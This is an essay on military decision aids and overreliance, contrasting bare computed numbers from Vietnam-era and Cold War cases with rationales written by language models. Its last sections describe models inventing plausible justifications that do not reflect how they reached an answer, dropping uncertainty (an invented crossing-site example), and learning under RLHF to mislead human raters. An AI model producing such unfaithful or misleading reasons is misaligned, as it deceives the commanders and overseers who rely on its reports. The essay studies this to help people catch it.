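# Generated Explanations, Bare Numbers and Commanders' Overreliance on Machine Advice

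## Decision aids, commanders and overreliance

A military decision aid is software that gives a commander or staff a judgment or recommendation, which they are free to accept or reject. The form of the output varies widely. Suppose a brigade holds a province where unrest is growing. One aid might show only the line "there is a 90% chance of an uprising," an example from *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a review of such software. Another might print a paragraph that recommends moving the reserve company to the provincial capital before Friday, because the police have left two checkpoints, calls for a march have tripled in a week and the only paved road floods after rain.

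The 90% is a computed indicator, a number that a machine or counting procedure produces and that a commander reads as a sign of how things stand. When it is shown without written reasons, it is a bare number. Commanders have long worked with bare numbers, most notoriously the body counts of the Vietnam War. The paragraph is newer and comes from a language model, a program that learns to write fluent text from vast amounts of existing text. The reasons in the paragraph are the model's rationale.

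A commander can't tell from "90%" alone what went into it. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the aid instead report that unrest followed within so many weeks in 90% of the past cases where certain indicators appeared. That is still a number, but it prompts the commander to ask which indicators were used and how many cases there were. For uprisings, Probasco and colleagues point out, there are hundreds of cases at most, while weather forecasters have orders of magnitude more. The generated paragraph answers some questions in advance and names two checkpoints that a patrol can go and look at. But a commander who reads a paragraph that already sounds finished may not send the patrol.

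### The staff and the course of action

Commanders have staffs because no one person can absorb everything that bears on a decision. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, describe this as spreading the mental load. Each section of the staff handles part of the information, such as intelligence on the enemy, the state of friendly forces, or supply, and passes its judgments upward. The basic unit of this work is the running estimate, a section's continually updated view of its area.

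The staff uses the estimates to develop courses of action, which are candidate plans that set out who does what, in what order and with what support, to achieve what the commander wants. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley quotes an Air Force colonel's example of a bomber that could attack from several directions, each with its own risks and its own needs for refueling, reconnaissance and suppression of air defenses. A staff normally develops more than one plan, tests each against what the enemy might do, compares them and recommends one. The commander accepts it, changes it or sends it back.

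Recommendations with reasons are routine in a headquarters. A major who recommends the northern approach has to say why, and the commander can ask who saw the bridge and how old the report is. After a few months, the commander also knows which majors oversell. A machine's written explanation looks much like the major's, and the commander may well read it with habits formed by working with majors.

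A decision aid can enter this process at several points. Probasco and colleagues collected uses from government and industry, including mapping friendly and enemy forces, which feeds the running estimate; generating courses of action and pairing weapons with targets, which is planning; and forecasting whether a course of action will succeed. The entry point affects how easily people can catch errors. If software mislabels a truck as a missile launcher, the label is easy to question while the truck is an object in a picture, but two steps later the label has become an assumption in a plan, and the commander sees only the plan. Often a captain on the staff is the first to accept or reject the machine's output, and the commander's decision depends on the captain's.

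Headquarters may have fewer captains. Richards and Arrington argue that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information but leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it. They point to Agent Network, a Pentagon system launched in June 2026, which continuously scans intelligence and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds. People still select the targets. Richards and Arrington worry that a thin staff will cope badly when the network fails or a section chief is lost. A smaller staff also loses the people who used to assemble the information, who were best placed to notice errors in it.

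### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance is accepting machine advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces underreliance to people who overrate their own abilities or have seen the machine err. Applying either term requires knowing whether the advice was right, which anecdotes tend to leave out. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a fighter pilot in an earlier Pentagon test who switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. The story alone doesn't show whether the assistant was sound, so we can't tell whether he was underrelying on it or was right to switch it off.

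Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information. It is one cause of overreliance, which is an act rather than a tendency. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came, as when a radar operator ignores an odd track that the software has not flagged. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt, as when the operator engages a friendly aircraft that the software has labeled hostile. Written explanations mainly affect errors of commission, because when there is no alert, there is no explanation to read. They can also contribute to errors of omission if a reader stops looking for information that the explanation left out.

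Bias only partly explains overreliance. Checking advice takes time, skill and access to the evidence, and someone who lacks all three will accept a lot of wrong advice even without bias.

### Why one acceptance rate is not enough

How often people follow a decision aid is almost useless as a measure of overreliance. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Officers who see only the recommendations follow 70 of them. When the developer adds written reasons, officers follow 80. These totals don't show whether the reasons helped, because they don't show how many of the recommendations the officers followed were right.

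| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| With reasons, first possibility | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| With reasons, second possibility | 62 | 18 | 80 |

In the first possibility, the officers accepted ten more correct recommendations and no more incorrect ones. In the second, they accepted two more correct recommendations and eight more incorrect ones. The total is the same in both cases, so only the separate shares of correct and incorrect advice accepted can distinguish them. Together, the two shares also give a measure of discrimination, which is how well a reader distinguishes correct advice from incorrect, apart from any general readiness to accept advice. An officer who accepts everything scores 100% on correct advice but has no discrimination.

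Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. Suppose officers who reject a wrong recommendation always find the correct answer (this is error recovery, and real people manage it less often), while officers who reject a right one always go wrong. With the recommendation alone, they make 70 correct decisions: the 60 right recommendations they accepted and the ten wrong ones they fixed. Now suppose that adding reasons raises acceptance to 78 of the right recommendations and 18 of the wrong ones. Correct decisions rise to 80, but the number of machine errors accepted nearly doubles, from ten to 18. That might be acceptable in a warehouse, but a commander would want to know about the increase in accepted errors if one of them could be a strike on the wrong building.

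Asking people how much they trust an aid is easier than planting errors in it and counting how many get through, but it is a poor substitute. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance is a behavior, and that trust is a state of mind that only partly drives it. People also rely on a machine to save time, cut their workload or avoid a risk. An officer who distrusts an aid may still take its plan because writing another would take an hour, and an officer who reports complete trust in it may still check each grid reference. Trust may also rise because the aid deserves it, and a trust score alone can't distinguish this from misplaced trust.

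### What armed forces now use

The most widely used American system is GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial language models. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported that, according to a senior official, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September, about half a million of them nearly every day. A day later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that higher figure from another official. One week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged in, so one count was probably out of date. Both are far higher than the roughly 80,000 people who used generative AI in the department when the second Trump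 administration began.

GenAI.mil produces mostly written text, so anyone who asks it for a recommendation gets sentences, usually including reasons. The Pentagon introduced the portal for back-office work and similar tasks. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the portal's version of ChatGPT as a chatbot for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Officials plan to extend such models to the secret and top secret networks. There is no public record of how often the portal's text is already used in advice to commanders.

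The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is used much closer to combat. It combines drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply data in one map. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had over 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, before the war with Iran. Since October 1, the Marine Corps has offered accounts to authorized personnel at every echelon of the commands covered (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The U.S. Army has had instructors develop a standard operator course that lasts only eight hours.

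*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes in detail the several forms Maven's output takes. The first is a marked object. Image-recognition software finds a possible target in live video and draws a yellow box around it. The box comes with no explanation, but an analyst can check it by looking inside it, which is about as easy as verification gets when the picture is clear. The second form is numerical. A user who selects a target can compare the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and an algorithm can rank them. It is not publicly known whether the ranking comes with any reasons.

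Maven also includes language-model tools. A former technology chief for the program has said that such models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. A 2023 Palantir demonstration, which illustrated planned features, showed an analyst asking an assistant about the battlefield and receiving proposed courses of action. The way the working system now displays a proposed course of action, and the amount of reasoning it includes, remain undisclosed.

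CSIS judges that Maven speeds up targeting without loss of rigor. Its most striking evidence is an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven performed as well as an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. This comparison measures output, and CSIS does not report how many wrong labels or poor rankings the 20 people caught or missed.

The Air Force experiments at Nellis, near Las Vegas, are the closest thing to a public test of machine-generated courses of action. They are part of DASH, a series of two-week trials in which company teams and one in-house team build software alongside military operators. The second trial, in the summer of 2025, dealt with matching aircraft and weapons to targets. The War Zone reported that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human teams took 16 minutes to produce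 three. Not all ten would have worked. A general gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a day with heavy cloud. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* rated the software's accuracy as on par with people's and mentioned one case where a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

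In the third trial, the task was to produce fuller plans covering routes, fuel, timing and risk. According to Henley, whose account is the Air Force's own, the software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Richards and Arrington caution that the 97% was the result of a single vendor that had cleaned and prepared the data beforehand, and that two weeks hardly amounts to a deployment.

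The comparison also scores only the machine's and the humans' plans, not how well humans judge the machine's plans, so it does not show whether an operator would have caught the 3% that failed. Henley reports that operators' trust grew. One operator called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests she was reading critically, but her remark does not measure how many bad plans she would have accepted. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the plans were presented as routes on a map, as tables of scores or with a written justification for each.

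### Two ways a rationale could matter

If a decision aid recommends an infrared weapon on a cloudy day and shows only a score, a tired operator has very little to judge the recommendation by. A language model could add an explanation that the target is hot, the weapon homes on heat, and the aircraft is 20 minutes away with enough fuel. Those statements could all be true and still leave out the cloud.

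Suppose a system recommends a strike and gives four reasons. One reader notices that none of them mentions the weather, and checks it. The rationale made the recommendation easier for this reader to check, because it showed what the recommendation was based on and therefore what had been left out. A second reader sees four sound reasons, well written in military style, and approves the strike. Probasco and colleagues expect problems like the second reader's. They warn that language models can fabricate justifications that fit what users expect but don't reflect how the model reached its answer, and that these justifications can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

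Both readers are plausible, and the same person could be either one at different times. Researchers could test which is more common by giving comparable people the same mix of right and wrong advice, with and without reasons, and comparing how much of the wrong advice they accept. The published figures on GenAI.mil, Maven and the Nellis trials cover users, speed and the quality of plans, but don't include that comparison.

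## How commanders questioned computed numbers, and how often it helped

Commanders had to decide whether to believe software's numbers long before software wrote paragraphs. A bare number comes with no argument to challenge, but a commander who doubts it can compare it with another number. If a staff claims that 500 trucks were destroyed in an area that never held more than 300, he can see that something went wrong without knowing how the staff counted them.

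Some officers and analysts in the Vietnam War and the late Cold War questioned computed numbers, and several of them were right. It is less clear whether being right changed what anyone did. Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often commanders accepted correct advice or how often they accepted incorrect advice.

### Grading the hamlets

In January 1967 the American mission in South Vietnam began grading the country's hamlets under the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES). Each month, the American advisor in each district rated all its hamlets on military, political, economic and social criteria. An A meant complete pacification, and a D meant it had hardly begun. E and a separate "VC" grade covered the places the government controlled least. Advisors sent their forms to province headquarters for review and then to Saigon, where a computer compiled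 them.

A colonel could not check a map of hamlets graded B and C against the true state of pacification, because there was no agreed measure of it. The Army-commissioned *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) admitted this. It tested reliability, meaning whether different observers would grade a hamlet alike, but not whether the grades were true.

To do this, they had students from Saigon University interview 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets, and analysts converted the answers into a second set of grades. Pool and colleagues then compared these with the advisors' grades, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation. The advisors' overall grades correlated at .35 with those from hamlet chiefs, .23 with the analysts' own reading of the interviews and .07 with those from villagers. The correlation was higher for security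 grades, at .53 with both chiefs and analysts. For development grades, which covered things like schools, clinics and public works, it was only .30 with chiefs and .14 with analysts.

Pool and colleagues still judged the system "basically sound" for the whole country and down to the district level, largely because so many grades came within one letter of the comparison. Against the villagers' answers, 68.9% of hamlets met that standard. But because most of the sampled hamlets had a B or a C, the researchers calculated that chance alone would produce 66.8% agreement. A commander who heard only "69% agreement" would have been reassured by a figure barely higher than chance. In fairness to the advisors, the comparison relied on only a handful of interviews per hamlet, and the resulting noise would have lowered any correlation.

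The better match with hamlet chiefs may be partly due to the advisor and the student having talked to the same man. Eighteen of the 40 advisors in the study named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources for the grades.

Checking was also least thorough in the least secure areas. Seven of the 11 advisors who considered their districts insecure visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets, compared with three of the 14 who thought security was good. The students didn't visit any E or VC hamlets because it was too dangerous.

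Pool and colleagues found no evidence that advisors raised their grades over a tour of duty to show progress, as skeptics might have expected. The advisors were optimistic about development, but on security they were, if anything, slightly more pessimistic than the other observers.

The study led to proposals for clearer wording on the form, more language training and more civilian advisors. Another proposal was to put an asterisk beside any grade that had changed because the advisor had changed his mind. Without the asterisk, a rise from C to B could mean that the guerrillas had left or that the advisor had visited for the first time. The system ran until 1973, and in a later version advisors answered fixed questions and the computer did the scoring. The questioning thus changed how the grades were produced, but none of the study's recommendations challenged a military decision that rested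 on them.

### Counting the dead

The people who counted enemy dead knew what their superiors wanted, even though a body count seems easier to define than pacification. According to an obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), Kinnard, who became a political scientist after his Army career, overheard a brigade commander tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders weren't hard to find, apparently meaning that the commander could be replaced.

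According to War Room, the Army War College's online journal, Kinnard later sent a 60-item survey to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. He published the results in *The War Managers*. The Wikipedia article *Vietnam War body count controversy*, citing the historian Lewis Sorley, reports that 61% of respondents said the body count was "often inflated." When Kinnard discussed the survey with The Washington Post, the 61% were described as having called the count "grossly exaggerated." Any number quoted without the question behind it risks being attached to a stronger claim in this way.

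Junior officers were blunter in a 1970 Army study of professionalism, also quoted in the Wikipedia article. They described quotas and orders to go out and recount until they had enough bodies. Because these recounts had a target, they could only push the number up, though a recount is normally the best check on a count.

Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he didn't know his division's body count and didn't much care, according to HistoryNet. A general could disregard the count within his own command, but it remained central to the strategy of attrition, which aimed at a "crossover point" where the enemy would lose soldiers faster than it could replace them.

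War on the Rocks makes a serious case that the American body count totals were off by no more than 15 or 20 percent, judging by what is now known of North Vietnamese losses. Small patrols were the most likely to inflate their figures, but artillery and bombing accounted for more of the count, and those estimates were more cautious. The generals in Kinnard's survey could still be right about inflated reports, since bodies that nobody found would have offset some of the invented ones. On this view, the mistake was to rely on a count that covered only one side of the crossover equation and left out how many soldiers North Vietnam could and would send. If so, much of the skepticism was misdirected, because even an accurate body count would have been a poor guide.

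### Trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

The Air Force came closer to automating the job in Laos. Under a program called Igloo White, aircraft dropped sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the South. The sensors picked up engine noise or ground vibration. A unit called Task Force Alpha ran a computer center in Thailand that used the signals to estimate when trucks would reach a given point. Aircraft circling nearby then bombed that point.

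The computer estimated the traffic, but the number of trucks destroyed came mostly from aircrews. According to CHECO (2020), an online copy of a secret wartime Air Force study, weather completely hid the results of nearly 40% of the sensor-directed strikes on trucks. The crews' reports were still the only available measure of these strikes, and between October 1970 and April 1971 crews reported destroying 338 trucks in 2,586 of them. General Alton Slay of the Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, later doubted that anyone could prove these strikes had destroyed even one truck.

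*The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history, reports that claims for all types of aircraft totaled 20,926 trucks destroyed or damaged that season. Task Force Alpha itself estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time, and North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970. General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, later said the claims were at times twice the enemy's entire truck inventory.

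Repairs explain only a small part of this excess. Mechanics can repair a damaged truck and another crew can hit it a month later, so the total "destroyed or damaged" can exceed the fleet even if every crew reports honestly. But most of the claims were for destroyed trucks. Crews of one bomber, the B-57G, reported hitting more than 1,900 trucks and listed fewer than 100 of them as only damaged.

The Air Force had a second count for at least its gunships, which were credited with 12,741 of the season's trucks. Gunship crews tried to record the images from their television and infrared sensors. Photo interpreters could verify no more than half of the reported hits from the tapes, and a hit did not always destroy a truck. Flames and explosions tended to blind the cameras, so some of the unverified hits may have been real.

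Air Force officers disagreed about the totals. Nalty quotes one who found them "impossible to prove" and another who was sure that every truck his wing claimed was gone. Doubt was routine outside the Air Force. The CIA treated inflation in pilot reports as a known fact in an early memorandum on truck losses in Laos. A White House summary of a Senate staff report, *Summary of Moose/Lowenstein Report on Laos* (1971), recorded that most officials, including Air Force officers, did not take the figures seriously and generally cut them by 30%.

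Taking 30% off 20,926 still leaves about 14,600 trucks, more than four times the number that Task Force Alpha thought were operating in southern Laos. The officials rejected the original number but still used it as their starting point, which falls short of error recovery.

The CIA's analysts did better in October 1970, when the staff of Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked how much of the enemy's supplies the bombing and ground raids had stopped during the rainy season. In CIA's *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970), the analysts declined to give a precise figure for the bombing. They wrote that pilot reports had wide margins of error and that the formulas for turning those reports into lost supplies gave results at odds with other intelligence. So they turned to that intelligence, which included reports from some of the enemy's more important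 supply stations. These showed the stations moving 22 tons a day in June and seven in July, which left bombers little to destroy. The Air Force's own figures also conflicted. Compared with the previous rainy season, reported truck losses were up by about a quarter, but secondary explosions, which usually accounted for most of the estimated losses, were down by a quarter. The analysts concluded that the amounts lost were small.

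None of this stopped the campaign, which continued until North Vietnam invaded the South in March 1972. The Air Force tightened its criteria and cut about 1,500 trucks from the 1970–71 total. A Pentagon review group decided that nobody could measure the amounts destroyed or their effect on the enemy, but still recommended that the bombing go on.

### A score for the balance of power

Soviet intelligence produced a number that was even harder to question. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence, describes a KGB computer model called VRYAN, from the Russian initials for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The government declassified the report in 2015. The model combined some 40,000 weighted elements into a single score for Soviet strength, with the United States fixed at 100. Soviet leaders would feel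 safe at 60 or, better, 70, and would consider their country dangerously inferior at 40. By 1984 the score was about 45.

The score of 45 couldn't be checked against observation the way a truck count can, because national strength isn't something anyone can count. To dispute the score, a member of the Politburo would have had to dispute its weights, which rested on the factors that Soviet analysts considered decisive in the Second World War. He might well have asked what tank production in 1943 had to do with submarines in 1984, but only if somebody had told him where the weights came from. The board's report doesn't describe any leader rejecting a score or acting on one. Historians still argue about how close the fears of those years came to causing a war.

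### Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known successful challenge took place in the same period. On the night of September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center south of Moscow when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. By Petrov's account, the system gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

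Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He told David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999 that he had reasoned nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He also had no confirmation from ground radar, and he knew the satellite system well enough to distrust it. He later said he had been only about 50 percent confident. Investigators eventually blamed the alert on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

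This is error recovery in the full sense, and it changed what Petrov told his superiors. No one knows what they would have done if he had reported a real attack. His main argument, that five missiles were far too few for a first strike, also depended on luck. If the clouds had produced 500 false launches, the total would have looked just like the attack he had trained for, and his only reasons to doubt the warning would have been the missing radar confirmation and his distrust of the equipment.

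If the same screen had included a rationale, the five missiles might have been described in fluent prose as a limited strike meant to kill the leadership in Moscow before the main attack. The false number would then have looked less odd.

### What a doubter needs

Like Petrov's comparison, which took seconds, the quickest check in Laos was brief, requiring only one sum. In early 1971 South Vietnamese troops attacked the trail in Operation Lam Son 719. Their Joint General Staff told President Thieu afterward that the operation had destroyed more than 170,000 tons of enemy ammunition. CHECO compared this with the Air Force's estimate that 160,000 tons of supplies of every kind had entered Laos in three whole campaigns. American reports put the loss at roughly 20,000 tons.

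A skeptic can reject a total for being implausible, but that check only catches absurd errors. The new figure of twenty thousand tons was still about a third of everything the Air Force believed had entered Laos that season. It may have been right, but it could also have been three times too high without anyone noticing, because it no longer contradicted anything else they knew.

A second count catches smaller errors if it uses different sources and the people making it have different incentives. The villagers' answers and the gunship tapes met that standard far better than the hamlet chiefs or the body recounts. A second count is even more useful when somebody can act on the difference. In October 1970, B-52s were bombing four stretches of road near the North Vietnamese border. Three were soon heavily cratered, while the fourth showed signs of repair and traffic. Analysts found that the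 bombs there were landing an average of 1,600 feet northwest of the aiming point. The radar directions were correct, but the target charts were wrong. Crews moved the release point 1,600 feet to the southeast, and the bombs began to land on target. The error was easier to correct because the craters were visible, the miss could be measured, and nobody's career depended on the old coordinates.

Others doubted a number because they knew where it came from. One special operations commander in Laos thought that forward air controllers, the airmen who find targets for strike aircraft, were "telling commanders what they want to hear." He could say that because he knew who was reporting and to whom. Knowing the source suggests which way a number is likely to be wrong but not by how much, which may be how officials ended up with a flat 30%.

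A definition also matters because people can't check a number without one. Colonel William Fairbrother, the wing commander who believed his truck claims, counted a truck as destroyed only if it exploded or burned. An interpreter with a tape could apply that rule and disagree with him. Nobody could check "45" or a 90% chance of an uprising that way. Probasco and colleagues' rewording of the uprising warning would help mainly because it turns the warning into a claim about past cases that a staff could look up.

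### Precise figures and hidden assumptions

Commanders often lack these aids for questioning a number, and a precise figure can hide their absence. After the 1970–71 season, the Seventh Air Force reported that 60,158 tons of cargo had entered Laos and that its campaign had destroyed, or forced the enemy to use up, all but 11.7% of it. Reporting that share to a tenth of a percentage point implied precision to about 60 tons. The underlying observations were fires and explosions seen at night from moving aircraft. Converting them to tons required the kind of formula that the CIA had called questionable a few months earlier.

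Momyer, who thought the campaign a success, later estimated that about a quarter got through. Thomas Thayer, who had analyzed the war for the Pentagon, judged that more than two-thirds of the cargo that started down the trail reached the battlefield, though he was looking at the bombing effort as a whole. With estimates that far apart, the ".7" in "11.7%" added no information, but it made the figure look like a measurement. Experimenters have since tested how security professionals respond to numerical probabilities, but those at least express uncertainty, unlike the 11.7% figure.

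Even the people who produced the numbers were unaware of some of the assumptions behind them. When North Vietnam invaded in 1972 with far more tanks and artillery than the Air Force had expected, General Lucius Clay of Pacific Air Forces asked how the sensors had missed so much. C. V. Sturdevant, one of his analysts, answered that the sensors had worked, but the estimates rested on the assumption that they covered the whole road network. They covered only the roads that the Americans knew about, and much of the equipment had probably come by others. Checking the sensors, their signals and the arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

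A written rationale might have helped here. If each estimate had come with a note that it assumed there were no unknown roads, someone might have asked how many there were.

### Doubted numbers that went up the chain

Oddly, many people in these cases passed on numbers they didn't believe. Junior officers in Vietnam reported body counts that, by their own account, nobody in the field took seriously. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described something similar. Moscow had told its stations abroad to watch for preparations for a nuclear attack, and officers reported alarming signs that they privately thought meaningless. Those reports then seemed to confirm that Moscow had been right to look for such preparations.

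Numbers could also grow as they moved up the chain of command. General Creighton Abrams's headquarters in Saigon claimed that Lam Son 719 had cut road traffic south of the town of Tchepone by 20%. President Nixon at first believed that the cut was 50%, and in a television interview in March 1971 he said "perhaps 75 percent." After the South Vietnamese withdrew, the sensors picked up slightly more southbound traffic on the trail than when the operation began. Nixon had political reasons to prefer the higher figure, and a bare number is easier to exaggerate than a statement such as "we saw fewer trucks on two roads for three weeks."

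Private doubt protects a decision only if it is reported with the number. A captain who thinks a count is inflated but forwards it without comment gives his commander the same information as a captain who believes it. Many captains had little else to send, and leaving a box on a form empty causes more trouble than entering a bad number. The crews' reports from Laos were poor evidence, but headquarters wanted a figure every month and had no better one.

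Doubt could also be misplaced. During the 1970–71 season, Task Force Alpha began to radio warnings of truck traffic directly to aircrews. According to CHECO, crews were skeptical at first and made little use of the warnings, though their confidence later improved somewhat. In March and April 1971, crews who had received the warnings reported destroying 1,885 trucks. CHECO declined to conclude that the early skeptics had underrelied on a good system, because the crews who received warnings might have found just as many trucks by searching for themselves. The count also came from the same sort of crew report that everyone was discounting.

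### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct data from the ship's computer and shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. Popular retellings often say instead that the computer mistook the airliner for a fighter.

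Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, and one reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The recordings showed no descent and no military code from the airliner. The investigators thought that an operator had probably picked up the code from a military aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, because he had not moved his equipment's search area along with the target. They attributed the other errors to stress and to crew members unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected.

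Some later writers put more of the blame on the machine. They note that the system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a different aircraft, so anyone who asked about the old number could have received the wrong plane's altitude. Even on that account, the system had the correct altitude of Flight 655 all along.

The altitude was available but awkward to get at. The large displays in front of the captain did not show it. An operator had to call it up on a small screen, which showed the current figure but not whether it was rising or falling. To see that the airliner was climbing, someone had to read the number, remember it, and compare it with a second reading a few seconds later, in a dark room full of shouted reports. This took little effort compared with checking in Laos, but with only minutes to decide, the difficulty was enough that the captain acted on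 the word "descending" and not on the numbers that contradicted it.

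## How a language model writes a recommendation and its reasons

The crew of the Vincennes turned altitude readings into the word "descending" themselves. In a headquarters that uses a language model, the model puts the readings into words and can add a recommendation and an argument for it within seconds.

### From a request to a paragraph

Suppose an operations officer asks a decision aid where a brigade should cross a river. The aid first assembles the text the model will work from. This usually includes the developer's standing instructions, the officer's question and any reports the aid finds by searching the headquarters' files. If the search misses a report, the model can't consider it.

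The model breaks all this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through many layers of calculation, which Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, compares to a conveyor belt. Each layer adjusts the lists to reflect more of the surrounding text, so "held" ends up with different numbers in "lightly held" than in "held a meeting." The last layer calculates how likely each possible next token is. The software picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

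The model writes both the recommendation and the reasons by repeating that step. It doesn't look up why it made the recommendation before writing the reasons. If the aid prints the recommendation first, the words "cross at Site B" are already in the text when the model starts on the reasons, and it produces the kind of reasons that usually follow such words. If the reasons come first, they can influence the choice, though it may already be settled. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research in which models' answers were settled before they generated any reasoning.

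### An invented example: the crossing site

Suppose the headquarters has only one log entry about Site B: "crossing site lightly held, 0.62, two drone passes, the newer nine hours old." The 0.62 is an indicator computed by image-recognition software. A language model might turn this invented entry into the following paragraph, which is also invented.

> Recommend crossing at Site B before first light. The enemy has moved troops north to protect the rail bridge, leaving only a light screen on the far bank. Drone reconnaissance confirms that the site is lightly held. The enemy does not expect a crossing in this sector and will need several hours to bring its reserve back. If the brigade moves now, it can secure the far bank before the reserve returns.

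A capable major could have written this, but most of it isn't in the log. The log has no record of troops moving north, so the model added that cause for the thin defense. It also added an enemy intention to protect the rail bridge and a belief that no crossing is coming, then arranged these into a sequence in which troops leave, a gap opens and a reserve returns some hours later. In the orders and histories a model is trained on, a weakly defended crossing normally comes with an explanation, so the model is likely to write one next.

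The paragraph has also lost information. "Confirms" has replaced the 0.62, which, taken at face value, leaves a 38% chance that the site is not lightly held. The present tense hides the nine hours. The commander also can't tell that "drone reconnaissance" means two passes, perhaps by the same drone with the same camera. If so, the second pass would probably have repeated any mistake the first made about, say, camouflage netting.

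Together, these omissions can change a commander's decision. Suppose the 0.62 was right at the time of the newer pass and that, if the site was lightly held then, there is a one in four chance that the enemy has since reinforced it. The probability that it is still lightly held is then 0.62 × 0.75, or about 0.47, ignoring the chance that a strongly held site has emptied. Some commanders would cross at 62% but not at 47%, and neither number is in the model's paragraph.

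The process doesn't guarantee that a figure in the input will appear in the output, and a commander who sees only the model's paragraph can't tell whether the model left anything out. A good model with careful instructions might well keep the 0.62 and the nine hours, and a developer can print the log line beside the paragraph.

### Traces, summaries and justifications

The Site B paragraph is a justification, which the model writes after the answer to support it. Many current models also produce a reasoning trace before they answer. Each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens that follow, including those of the answer, so the trace can affect the answer, while a later justification can't. A trace for Site B might include the sentence "0.62 is not high and nine hours is a long time, but the bridging equipment is too far from the other two sites."

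Users often see only a summary of the trace. For Site B, the summary might read "Compared three sites on enemy strength and available equipment," which is accurate but leaves out the doubt. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all show users what seem to be summaries instead of the traces. An officer who uses Gemini or ChatGPT through the Pentagon's portal therefore probably sees a summary at most.

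The written reasons may come from a different model than the answer. To compare how readers respond to the different texts, Palod and colleagues took answers and traces from DeepSeek R1. They had GPT-4o-mini summarize the traces and DeepSeek V3 write justifications for R1's answers. A company could build a decision aid the same way, and its users would see a single continuous reply.

Palod and colleagues also caution against treating the full trace as a record of the model's calculations. They cite experiments showing that a model can reach a correct answer even when its trace means nothing to a reader.

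### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

A language model writes fluently however thin the reports it is given. It can write "the far bank will support tanks" just as smoothly when the far bank is a marsh, whereas a captain who never looked at the bank tends to get vague about it. Fluent prose is therefore weak evidence that a model's recommendation is right.

After learning from existing text, most models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. This rewards correct answers, but when raters miss errors, it also rewards wrong answers that look right.

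In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no attempt to make a model deceptive. They hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each reader had three minutes to choose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage, after seeing the passage and a model's choice with its argument. Separately, ten students who could program in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a model's program would work, and they could run it. None of the participants knew whether an answer came from the model before or after it was trained on approval.

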